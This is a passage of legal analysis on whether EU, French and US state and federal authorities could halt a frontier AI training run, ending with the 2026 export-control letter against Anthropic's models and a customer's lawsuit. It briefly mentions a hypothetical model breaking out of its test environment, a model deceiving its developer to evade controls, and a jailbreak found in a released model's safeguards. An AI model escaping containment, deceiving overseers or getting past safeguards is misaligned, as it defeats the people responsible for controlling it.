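### Whether those powers reach a training run

Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model limits its availability on the market, and the French company's model is not on the market yet. The Commission would have a better argument under its power to request measures that reduce a risk. Before using that power, the Commission would have to evaluate the model and find a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at Union level. If the model had broken out of its test environment during training, officials could argue that only a pause would reduce the danger.

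The company would reply that Article 2(8) puts its training run outside the Act, and it would probably win if it had never released or used the model. Its argument would be weaker if an early version were already on sale while it continued to train the same model. Under the guidelines, both versions count as one model that is already on the market, so the exclusion for development before release no longer clearly applies. Reinforcement learning on a released model is therefore the training that the Commission could most plausibly stop.

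The Commission may also open a "structured dialogue" with a developer before requesting a measure. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission may make them binding by decision. Had OpenAI offered its August pause in such a dialogue, the Commission could have made it legally binding. This is the closest the Act comes to a halt order, but the developer has to volunteer, and one with no model in the EU might question whether the procedure covered it.

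A developer might prefer to pay the fine. One with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion would owe at most €600 million, roughly the cost of computing for the whole run at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. A company with more revenue could face a much larger fine relative to the cost of the run, but the fine itself would not stop the training.

The July 2026 amendments gave the AI Office stronger investigative powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Inspectors may enter business premises in the Union, copy records and seal rooms "for the duration of, and to the extent necessary for, the inspection". The Office can also impose daily penalties on a company that refuses an inspection. Sealing a machine room might interrupt training inside it. But if inspectors kept the room sealed only to keep the chips off, they would go beyond what was necessary for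 the inspection, and the company could challenge the decision at the EU's Court of Justice.

### Models that stay inside the company

Suppose 60 days into the run, the French company gives its engineers a checkpoint to help write code. Lawyers disagree about whether this internal use brings the model under the Act. The question matters because developers sometimes use a model for months before selling it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before release.

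On the narrow reading, the Act does not cover the checkpoint. Article 2 refers to putting *systems* into service but only to placing *models* on the market, and nobody outside the company can use the checkpoint. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, a company that tests models for dangerous behaviour, favours the broad reading. He argues that the checkpoint needs tools and permissions to be useful, and that connecting it to them creates an AI system. The Act defines putting a system into service to include supplying it "for own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, when a developer builds its model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. He adds that the Commission's guidelines list use in internal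 processes as an example of placing a model on the market. If the narrow reading were right, the Act would cover an internal system built on a weak, specialised model but not one built on the developer's most capable model.

The company could challenge the third step, because a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. Pistillo himself uses that rule to reject a recital that would widen the exemption for science. Recital 97 also makes an exception for purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The company would have trouble claiming that exception if it were using the checkpoint to write code for its next commercial model.

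It might instead claim the exemption for scientific research. Pistillo compares this with EU chemicals law, which counts work as scientific research if it is done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, but counts scaling up production as product development. By analogy, a small model trained to study deception would be exempt, while a system used to improve the training of commercial models would not be. He admits that the analogy has limits, because the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and is still used for science.

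The broad reading is more likely to prevail for a checkpoint in daily commercial use in France, since the Act expressly covers a system that a company supplies to itself. That reading would let the Commission investigate the use and perhaps restrict it. A restriction would slow the engineers who depended on the checkpoint, but the Commission would still need a separate argument to stop the training that produces the next version.

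### What a European training ban would need

Legislators could close these gaps by removing large training runs from the exclusion in Article 2(8) and amending Article 93 to include a power to suspend them. Authority for such a law is hard to find, because the Union may act only where its treaties permit and none of them mentions AI. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which allows laws that align national rules to improve the internal market.

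In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a directive that banned most tobacco advertising. It held that the article, now Article 114, gives the Union no general power to regulate the market, and that much of the ban did nothing to remove obstacles to trade. The Court has been more permissive since. It upheld a ban on selling most oral tobacco, and in 2014 it upheld the European securities regulator's emergency power to ban short selling, a way of betting that a price will fall. The Union can therefore use Article 114 to give an EU body the power to order private companies to stop an activity.

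To ban training, the Union would have to show that national rules differed, or probably would, and that the differences harmed the internal market. If France licensed large runs and Ireland did not, developers would have a reason to train in Ireland, and the Commission would have a respectable case. Fear of catastrophe could explain why the common rule was strict, but would not satisfy the article on its own. Nuclear material avoided this problem because the member states signed a separate treaty in 1957, Euratom, that gave a European body ownership of most of it.

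The ordinary procedure also requires a qualified majority of governments and the European Parliament's approval. The Commission proposed the latest AI amendments in November 2025, and they took effect 250 days later, on 27 July 2026. That was quick for EU legislation but more than twice as long as the French training run.

Article 122 TFEU is much faster. It lets the Council, where national governments sit, adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation" without a vote in Parliament. During the 2022 energy crisis, the Council took 16 days to turn a Commission proposal on saving gas into law. In a severe enough electricity shortage, the Council could probably ration power in a way that slowed data centres. Article 122 would be a weak legal basis for halting training because a model was dangerous, since it mainly concerns economic difficulties such as shortages. The legal case would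 be stronger after an AI attack had cut off power or closed banks, but the training run might be over by then. Parliament could also sue, as it did in 2025 when the Council used Article 122 for defence loans.

Export law gives the EU less power to stop training. The EU's dual-use regulation of 2021 controls goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses when they leave the Union. It also covers files sent abroad electronically, brokering, and technical help for weapons programmes. It rests on the Union's power over foreign trade, so it does not suit a purely domestic activity. The EU could put model weights on the control list, and the French company would then need a licence to send them to Texas but not to make them. Transfers between member states are mostly free, so the company could usually copy a checkpoint to Germany and resume training there.

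### What France could do alone

France would not have to wait for the EU to act. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security is "the sole responsibility of each Member State", and the AI Act does not affect that responsibility. But in 2020 the Court of Justice held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. A French order to halt AI training might still have to comply with EU rules if it hindered companies from other member states, and France would then have to justify it on grounds of public security and show that it was proportionate.

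The company might also argue that the AI Act prevents France from imposing its own restrictions. The Act's first recital (reproduced in Springlex, 2024) describes a uniform legal framework that includes the development of AI, and warns member states against restrictions that the Act does not authorise. France could reply, more convincingly, that the Union cannot have harmonised an activity that Article 2(8) places outside the Act. That reply would become weaker the further a court extended the Act's duties back into training. French regulators could not use the Act itself against the model, because the Commission alone enforces the chapter on general-purpose models.

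France would still need authority in its own law. Its parliament could pass a statute, and in a real emergency the government might act without one. In May 2024, during riots in the French Pacific territory of New Caledonia, the Prime Minister blocked TikTok there for two weeks. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled in April 2025 that exceptional circumstances can justify such a step if it is indispensable, temporary and the only adequate measure immediately available. It annulled the block because the government had set no end date and had not required the block to end once a milder measure became possible.

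A French order modelled on that ruling could halt the run for a few weeks after an alarming test, while officials worked out safeguards. The company would argue that disconnecting the data centre from outside networks would be milder. It could ask an emergency judge to rule within 48 hours, although in 2024 such a judge refused to suspend the TikTok block because the challengers had not shown urgency. The final ruling came more than ten months after the block ended. With the same delay, a company would win its case long after its training should have finished.

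France's other powers would do less. The foreign fund's 5% stake is too small to trigger France's review of foreign investments. The dual-use regulation lets a member state restrict exports for reasons of public security even if the items are not on the common list, as the Netherlands did with chipmaking machines in 2023. France could use this power to keep the finished weights in the Union, but the company could go on training.

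### A Texas company that sells in Europe

Suppose a company is training a model in Texas and already sells an older one in France. The AI Act applies to the older model even though the company is American. If the company also plans to sell the new model in Europe, it may have to notify the Commission before training ends. The AI Office could then request information about both models. It could fine the company for ignoring a request, restrict the older model if it posed a serious risk, and keep the new one off the European market. Its inspectors could visit an office in Paris but not the data centre in Texas, because their right of entry ends at the Union's borders.

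The Commission might still influence the run by saying that it would never allow the model into Europe. If a quarter of the company's expected revenue came from European customers, its directors might slow down to satisfy the AI Office. Or they might train as planned and sell the model everywhere else. Some developers have already delayed or withheld models in the EU. A threat to withdraw the old model unless the company stopped training the new one would put more pressure on the directors. But that threat would be hard to defend unless the old model was dangerous or the new one was a continuation of it.

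## State powers and federal preemption, 2024 to 2026

States have general authority to regulate businesses inside their borders to protect health, safety and welfare, so the Texas legislature could ban the example run without Congress's permission. State officials still need a statute before they can order anyone to stop. A valid federal law also displaces any state law that conflicts with it, a rule called preemption. No state has passed a law that lets an official halt a training run, and California came closest in 2024.

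### California's vetoed shutdown rule

The California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in late August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, so it would have applied to the example run if the data centre had been in California. Before starting training, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined this to include stopping the training and every copy of the model the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to state in writing when it would carry out a shutdown. Companies that rent out computing on this scale would have needed the ability to cut off a customer's machines.

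The bill did not let any official order a shutdown. The developer would have decided when its own conditions for one were met. The state's Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction against a developer that broke the rules, for example by starting to train without a safety protocol, but a judge would probably have let the run resume once the developer had written one.

The bill also banned using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, with an exception for training and testing. A developer whose checkpoint failed its safety tests could therefore have kept training it, subject to a general duty to take reasonable care.

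For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For the example run, estimated earlier at $560 million, those caps would be about $56 million and $168 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the most expensive models when smaller ones could be as dangerous. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, won a seat in Congress in November 2026. He now proposes federal safety requirements, with independently verified standards and fines, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

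### What the enacted state laws can do

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53. SB 53 applies from the start of a training run, because it counts as a developer anyone who has started training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations. That total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the law would cover runs like the ones OpenAI paused in August.

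Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must explain how the company decides whether to release a model or use it extensively internally, but need not explain how it decides whether to keep training.

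Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone may die or suffer serious injury. Under the law's narrow definition, loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone, although a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls can count even if nobody is hurt. An event like the Hugging Face break-in, which injured nobody, might not have qualified.

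SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of the example run's computing cost. It contains no general power to seek an injunction. But it does penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If a company's framework promised to pause training after a bad test result, continuing to train would be unlawful.

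The Attorney General might then be able to get an injunction under an older statute, California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets him ask a court to stop business practices that violate other statutes. The company would argue that legislators dropped SB 1047's injunctions and chose fines instead. But SB 53 expressly preserves existing remedies, so the Attorney General would have a reasonable case. He could bring it only if the promise to pause was still in the company's framework when the company broke it. A developer may change its framework first and publish the change, with a justification, up to 30 days later.

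California enacted two AI auditing laws in September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating expert organisations to assess AI risks. Its author calls the framework voluntary in a press release from the Office of Sen. McNerney, and the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) confirms that developing a model does not require an audit under it. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from January 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules from the register or refer the case to the Attorney General. Both laws regulate auditors, and neither prevents developers from training models.

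New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a provision that looks more like a licence. Under the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. As with plutonium or anthrax, the activity is unlawful until the company has met the requirements. But the statement need only give names, addresses, contacts and owners. A privately held company must list every owner with 5% or more, so the foreign fund would appear on it. The provision sets no safety standard that an applicant could fail.

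The regulator must give notice and hold a hearing before it may act against a developer that has not filed. New York's Attorney General also has an older power to ask a court to stop a business from persistently breaking the law. The Attorney General might use it against a company that trained in the state for months without filing, but the company could end the case by submitting the form.

New York also requires developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the Act's signing to December 2025 and its final amendments to March 2026. Those amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

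Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which defines catastrophic risk using the same numbers as California's law (Illinois General Assembly, *Public Act 104-0538*). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that it is the first American law to require independent audits of large AI developers, and that its maximum penalties equal New York's. The audits check whether a developer has complied with the Act, but because they are annual, a 116-day training run could start and finish between two of them. They begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)).

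Private citizens have little power to enforce these laws. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits, while California lets employees who suffer retaliation for raising safety concerns sue and seek an injunction. Such an injunction could give an employee her job back, but it would not stop the training run she had complained about.

### Land, water and electricity

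States and cities have more direct control over the buildings where training happens. A city can refuse to zone land for a data centre. State agencies and utilities can withhold a grid connection, a water permit or an air permit for backup generators.

State officials and local voters restricted data centres in 2026. Texas paused grid approvals for them in August. In November, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* cites a lower count, reported by the technology site Tom's Hardware, of about 33 restrictive measures passed out of about 45 data centre measures on local ballots. Crowell & Moring's figure is close to the total on the ballot, so the firm may have counted every measure. According to Landes, voters worried mainly about electricity bills, noise and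 strain on infrastructure.

The example company already has its building and grid connection, so a pause on approvals would not affect the current run. Zoning changes usually let an existing lawful use continue. Since 2023 Texas has also required cities that end such a use to compensate the owner with money or with time to recover the investment. The restrictions would affect the company later if it wanted a second building for its next model, but it could build in another state.

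Officials have some power over a site that is already running. A 2025 Texas law requires large new electricity users, generally those drawing 75 megawatts or more, to be able to cut their demand in a grid emergency. The example cluster needs about 70 megawatts before cooling, so the law would probably cover the site if it connected after 2025. But officials can use this rule only when the grid is short of power, and the company might keep training on its own generators. A regulator could also suspend a water or air permit if the company broke its terms. A court would probably reject a suspension based on the model's danger, because that goes beyond the purpose of a permit law.

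### Nuisance suits and disaster declarations

Officials in every state can ask a court to stop a public nuisance, an activity that unreasonably interferes with public health, safety or comfort. Courts have used this doctrine against polluting factories and badly stored explosives. A state attorney general could argue that training a model able to attack the power grid is like storing explosives next to a town.

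Nuisance law fits training better than it fits finished products. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against the drug maker Johnson & Johnson for its part in the opioid crisis, partly because nuisance law had traditionally dealt with the use of land or with crimes. Training happens on a particular piece of land, but the harm has not yet occurred, and judges stop a future nuisance only when the evidence shows it is very likely. The size of the run would not help the attorney general meet that standard, though a failed safety test might if the model had already broken out of the company's network.

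A governor could act faster by declaring a disaster. The Texas Disaster Act defines a disaster to include an imminent threat of widespread damage from a "cybersecurity event". After declaring one, the governor may control who occupies premises in the disaster area, and may commandeer private property, subject to compensation, if he finds this necessary to cope with the disaster. Commandeering a data centre would let officials switch off its chips, whereas removing the staff would leave the chips running until something broke.

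The governor's emergency power is the strongest existing state power over the example run. Governors used similar laws to close lawful businesses during the Covid pandemic, and Texas closed its bars by executive order in June 2020. A declaration lasts 30 days unless the governor renews it, so covering the run's expected 116 days would take one declaration and three renewals.

The company would argue, as the English company would under the Civil Contingencies Act, that no threat is imminent while the model stays in one building. A governor with an alarming test result would have a good answer, especially in the first few weeks, because courts have generally given governors some latitude at the start of an emergency. The governor's position would weaken with each renewal, because officials would have had time to disconnect the outside lines and secure the checkpoint, and the legislature to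 decide whether to pass a permanent law.

### Four grounds for challenging a state halt

A company stopped by a state could argue that federal law or the Constitution leaves the decision to Washington. It could say that:

- a federal statute expressly forbids the state law
- the state law conflicts with federal law, or Congress has taken over the whole field
- the state law burdens interstate trade too heavily
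- the state law interferes with American foreign policy

No federal statute currently expressly preempts state control of AI training. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a budget bill provision meant to discourage states from regulating AI for several years.

The arguments for conflict and field preemption are not much stronger. Export law covers transfers, IEEPA covers foreign property, and the DPA mobilises industry, so a court could not easily conclude that Congress meant any of them to occupy the field of AI safety. The company might cite the June 2026 executive order, which declined to authorise federal licensing of new models, but that order does not take any power away from Texas.

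**The dormant Commerce Clause** is a doctrine that courts have inferred from Congress's power over interstate trade. It mainly forbids states to favour their own businesses over outsiders. A Texas law that stopped every large AI training run in the state, whoever owned the company, would not do that.

The Supreme Court made the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine harder to use in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows confined too tightly to turn around, although nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states. Farm groups argued that California was in effect regulating farms in Iowa and North Carolina. The Court upheld the dismissal of their lawsuit by 5 to 4. The four dissenters wanted a lower court to weigh the burden on trade, but all nine justices agreed that a state law is not invalid merely because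 it has large effects elsewhere.

California could therefore probably ban in-state sales of models whose developers had no shutdown plan, even if the developers trained them in Texas. A Texas developer could adopt a plan, or keep training without one and give up its Californian customers. California could not order it to stop training, because the Court still distinguishes rules about what people sell in a state from rules that directly govern conduct wholly outside it.

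The company's most speculative argument would be foreign affairs preemption. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust, because it undercut the President's agreements with Germany and other countries on compensation. The company could argue that a state halt on training undercuts the administration's policy of competing with China in AI. But if a general wish to compete were enough to preempt state law, states could not tax or regulate any company with a Chinese rival. The argument would be stronger if the United States signed an international agreement on AI training and a state imposed stricter limits.

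### The nuclear moratorium that survived

In 1976 California barred new nuclear power plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of their most radioactive waste. Two utilities sued, and the Supreme Court decided the case in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). The company in Texas could expect a federal judge to read this decision closely, because it concerned a state that had blocked a dangerous technology while the federal government was promoting it.

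The Court held that Congress had reserved nuclear safety for the federal licensing agency, so a state ban based on fear of radiation would have been invalid. But Congress had left states to decide whether they needed a new power plant and whether it was worth the cost. California said its reason was economic, because without permanent disposal, waste could pile up and force plants to close, leaving customers to pay for replacement electricity.

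The justices accepted this explanation and declined to investigate the legislators' actual motives. They also rejected the argument that the moratorium frustrated the federal policy of encouraging nuclear power, because Congress had not meant to promote nuclear power regardless of other concerns. Justices Blackmun and Stevens agreed with the result but thought California could also have refused new plants for safety reasons.

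A state AI moratorium would start from a stronger position than a nuclear one, because Congress has not reserved AI safety for a federal agency. A state could openly say that it was stopping training because it feared the models. It would need an economic justification only if Congress took over AI safety as it took over nuclear safety. Even in that case, the data centre restrictions that voters passed in 2026 would probably survive, because concerns about electricity bills and noise are the kind of purpose the Court accepted in 1983.

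The economic argument is harder to apply to a training run already under way. California's moratorium applied to future plants, and the reason for it was the risk that customers would pay for plants that might have to shut. By the time the Texas run starts, the company has already paid for the building and the grid is already carrying the extra load. A state could still object to the monthly power consumption, but it would have to explain why it was closing this customer and not an aluminium smelter that used as much power.

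### The federal push against state laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It told the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states, on grounds that included burdening interstate commerce. It also told the Commerce Department to identify the most onerous laws, and states with such laws risked losing some federal broadband money. The order did not itself cancel any state law. Representative Ted Lieu's office responded the next day that "only Congress" could create a framework that preempts state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days later.

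Lieu's office was right about the law. A President can direct government lawyers to sue a state, but to win they must identify a statute or constitutional rule that the state has broken. After the pork decision, a claim that a state AI law burdens interstate commerce is hard to win unless the law discriminates against out-of-state businesses. The order also asked for a legislative proposal to preempt state AI laws. That proposal was to exempt most state laws on data-centre infrastructure, which would have left the local ballot measures largely unaffected.

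Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of such legislation on 4 June 2026. Their Great American AI Act would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the draft's definition of development as "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment", which includes training. The draft would have blocked a state ban on large training runs whatever its purpose, so the economic reasoning of 1983 would not have saved a law that singled out AI training.

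The draft would have preserved laws of general applicability. A governor who commandeered the Texas data centre would therefore argue that his disaster law applied to every building in the state. The company would answer that his order applied to one training run and involved no flood or fire. The draft would support either reading, and the outcome might depend on whether he had evidence of an actual cyberattack.

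The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, narrowed the clause. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and verification, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, but does not explain how a ban on new obligations would affect duties already in force. Lawyers for the three states would raise that point.

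The clause as summarised would displace state rules on transparency, audits and reporting, but it would not expressly block a state ban on training. A company challenging such a ban would have to rely on conflict preemption, arguing that a bill that lets the Commerce Secretary suspend development in an emergency leaves no room for state governors to do the same. The state would reply that the summary describes this power as the exclusive route for "any federal actor" and does not mention state actors.

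After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, Trahan changed course. On 19 November she described a revised bill that would preempt state laws weaker than the federal rules but keep more protective ones, "to create a federal floor". A week later she had not published the text, according to Broadband Breakfast, which also questioned whether Obernolte would stay on the bill. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-ranking post, has said he would reject a bill that made the federal standard a ceiling, and is drafting his own bill with a federal floor.

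If a federal law set only minimum requirements, state reporting laws that required more would survive. A state power to halt training would be harder to classify. It would be more protective than a federal law with no such power. But if the federal law had its own procedure for emergency suspensions, with hearings and time limits, a developer would argue that a state halt bypasses those safeguards. The drafters could settle the question with a sentence stating whether states may stop a training run that federal officials have allowed to continue.

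## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models and the review system that followed

In June 2026, while Congress was debating whether states may regulate AI developers, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models by sending it a letter under export law. Ten days earlier, President Trump had told his officials to set up a voluntary review of new models. Neither the letter nor the review requires anyone to ask permission to train a model, but critics say that together they amount to a licensing system for releases.

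### Nineteen days in June

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave agencies until 1 August to write a framework under which developers could show the government their most advanced models before release. The National Security Agency would run classified tests to decide which models the framework covered. The final order allowed 30 days for review. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Trump had dropped a planned 90-day review after industry leaders said it would slow them down against China.

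Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public about a week later. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had shared only with selected partners because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had extra safeguards meant to block that kind of work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring a licence before it exported, reexported or transferred either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, reports that Anthropic may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic said it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Commerce published nothing in the Federal Register, but Bloomberg published the letter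 four days later.

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, the letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. A French engineer at Anthropic could therefore work with Mythos again after two weeks, but still needed a licence for Fable, the model with more safeguards.

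Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos remained available only to approved American organisations. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so other developers do not know exactly what would satisfy Commerce.

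### Two accounts of the trigger

Both sides agree that another company found a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards. News reports identified the company as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power. The two sides disagree about how serious the discovery was and whether Anthropic responded properly.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said the jailbreak gave users something that worked as a cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate and turned to export controls only when that failed. Another unnamed official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered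 export controls on latest AI models*.

Anthropic said a tester had used a narrow technique to find a handful of minor flaws that the government already knew about, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported the company in an open letter. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said the information was far more useful to defenders than to attackers, according to the Cato Institute.

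A third explanation, reported in the press, was that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that this report rests on a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with it.

The outside evidence on the technical question favours Anthropic. Hoefer distinguishes two tests that a government might apply: whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do, and whether it has a dangerous ability at all, however common. He thinks critics underrate the second test, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. But Commerce's choice is hard to explain under either test. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, Fable added little to what adversaries could already do. If the ability alone was enough, Commerce should have sent a letter about GPT-5.5 too.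 The remark about recklessness suggests that Commerce was reacting partly to Anthropic's behaviour, which neither of the legal provisions it cited addresses.

### The two legal provisions in the letter

The June letter covered every foreign person worldwide, whereas is-informed letters usually concern particular buyers. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has often told makers of chips and chipmaking equipment that they need licences to supply particular Chinese customers, and published a wider rule later. A letter can also cover a whole country, as in April 2025, when BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. The only public record of that requirement was Nvidia's filing with investors, according to a July 2026 article in the National Law Review.

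Lutnick cited section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence for "specific" exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' capabilities give some basis for this fear, but it knows of no precedent for using the section against every foreigner, regardless of country or use. Under the deemed-export rule, showing technology to a French engineer in California counts as an export to France, which is not one of the listed countries.

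The government's best answer is that a Chinese intelligence officer could use a Canadian's account, and Anthropic would see only a Canadian. However, R Street points out that the letter did not stop an American from querying the model and forwarding the answers abroad. The officer could also borrow an American's account, so a ban based on nationality is a poor match for the danger.

Lutnick also cited section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which fits a worldwide order better because it has no list of countries. It lets Commerce control emerging technologies that are essential to national security, including through interim controls, and it expressly mentions telling a person that a licence is required. But the power covers technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process, which must include a public comment period. Nobody had commented on Fable, which was three days old. The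 government could reply that Commerce asked for comments in 2018 on a list of candidate technologies that included AI. But that list named the whole field, and relying on it would make almost any software developer's product eligible.

Commerce also has to show that it was controlling a "technology", which ECRA defines as information necessary for developing, producing or using another item. Mayer Brown notes that the letter does not identify that item, and that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Lutnick did not rely on the unenforced January 2025 control on weights, which would not have covered people who only sent questions to the model.

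Commerce could have acted openly without losing time. In January 2026 it changed its licensing policy for chip exports to China through a published rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect without a comment period.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Both provisions allow controls only on exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Copying the weights to London would plainly be an export. But when a customer in London types a question and Anthropic's American servers send back an answer, the weights stay in America. The order against Fable's ordinary users was lawful only if that exchange counts as an export or a release of technology.

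In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code, according to Mayer Brown. All three opinions were still on BIS's website when the firm wrote, and companies have relied on them for years. The opinions do not bind courts, but since *Loper Bright* judges have given most weight to agency readings that are old and consistent. BIS's new reading is recent and departs from its earlier opinions.

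Congress has also behaved as if BIS lacked the power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, the bill on remote use that BIS had supported. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both read the bill as evidence that existing law does not go that far. It is only limited evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt about what the law already covers. The Senate had not passed the Act by mid-November, so Commerce still had no new authority.

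Rozenshtein offers the government's most promising argument, which is that the model's *answers* may be technology. If an answer contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled hacking tool, sending it to a foreigner releases that information, so the argument doesn't depend on the weights. But most answers, such as a contract summary that Fable writes for a Canadian, contain no controlled information. Rozenshtein says that a ban on all foreign use would therefore depend on showing that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was the point in dispute. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that the letter names the models but never mentions their answers.

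According to the essay, Commerce is also likely to raise distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and uses the answers to train a copy. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. Commerce could argue that if enough answers can reproduce the model, giving access amounts to handing over the technology slowly. The essay's answer is that people can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough effort, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. Because distillation takes so many questions, it might justify limits on heavy users or a ban on suspicious accounts, but it is a weak reason for cutting off an ordinary customer such as a law firm in Toronto.

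If these arguments failed, Anthropic could turn to the EAR's exclusion for published work, which the Harvard essay suggests might cover a model available to the public. This defence is in tension with the claim that customers receive nothing when they use a model. Anthropic would need it only if a court rejected that claim, and the court might still find that Anthropic had published only the model's answers.

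The government would probably have lost on Fable's ordinary customers but won on foreign employees who could access the weights. Hoefer describes the underlying problem as a poor fit between export rules, which officials wrote for separate transfers of identifiable things, and a hosted model, which anyone can use at any time.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, brought the first challenge. The American legal software company has employees in Canada and had built its platform on Fable. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claims a contractual right to use the model and argues that the government exceeded its authority under both ECRA and IEEPA.

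The Canadian employees matter to the case because Commerce had told Anthropic to exclude them. The letter did not forbid Legion's American staff to use Fable. They lost access because Anthropic switched the model off for everyone, and the government could blame that decision on Anthropic.

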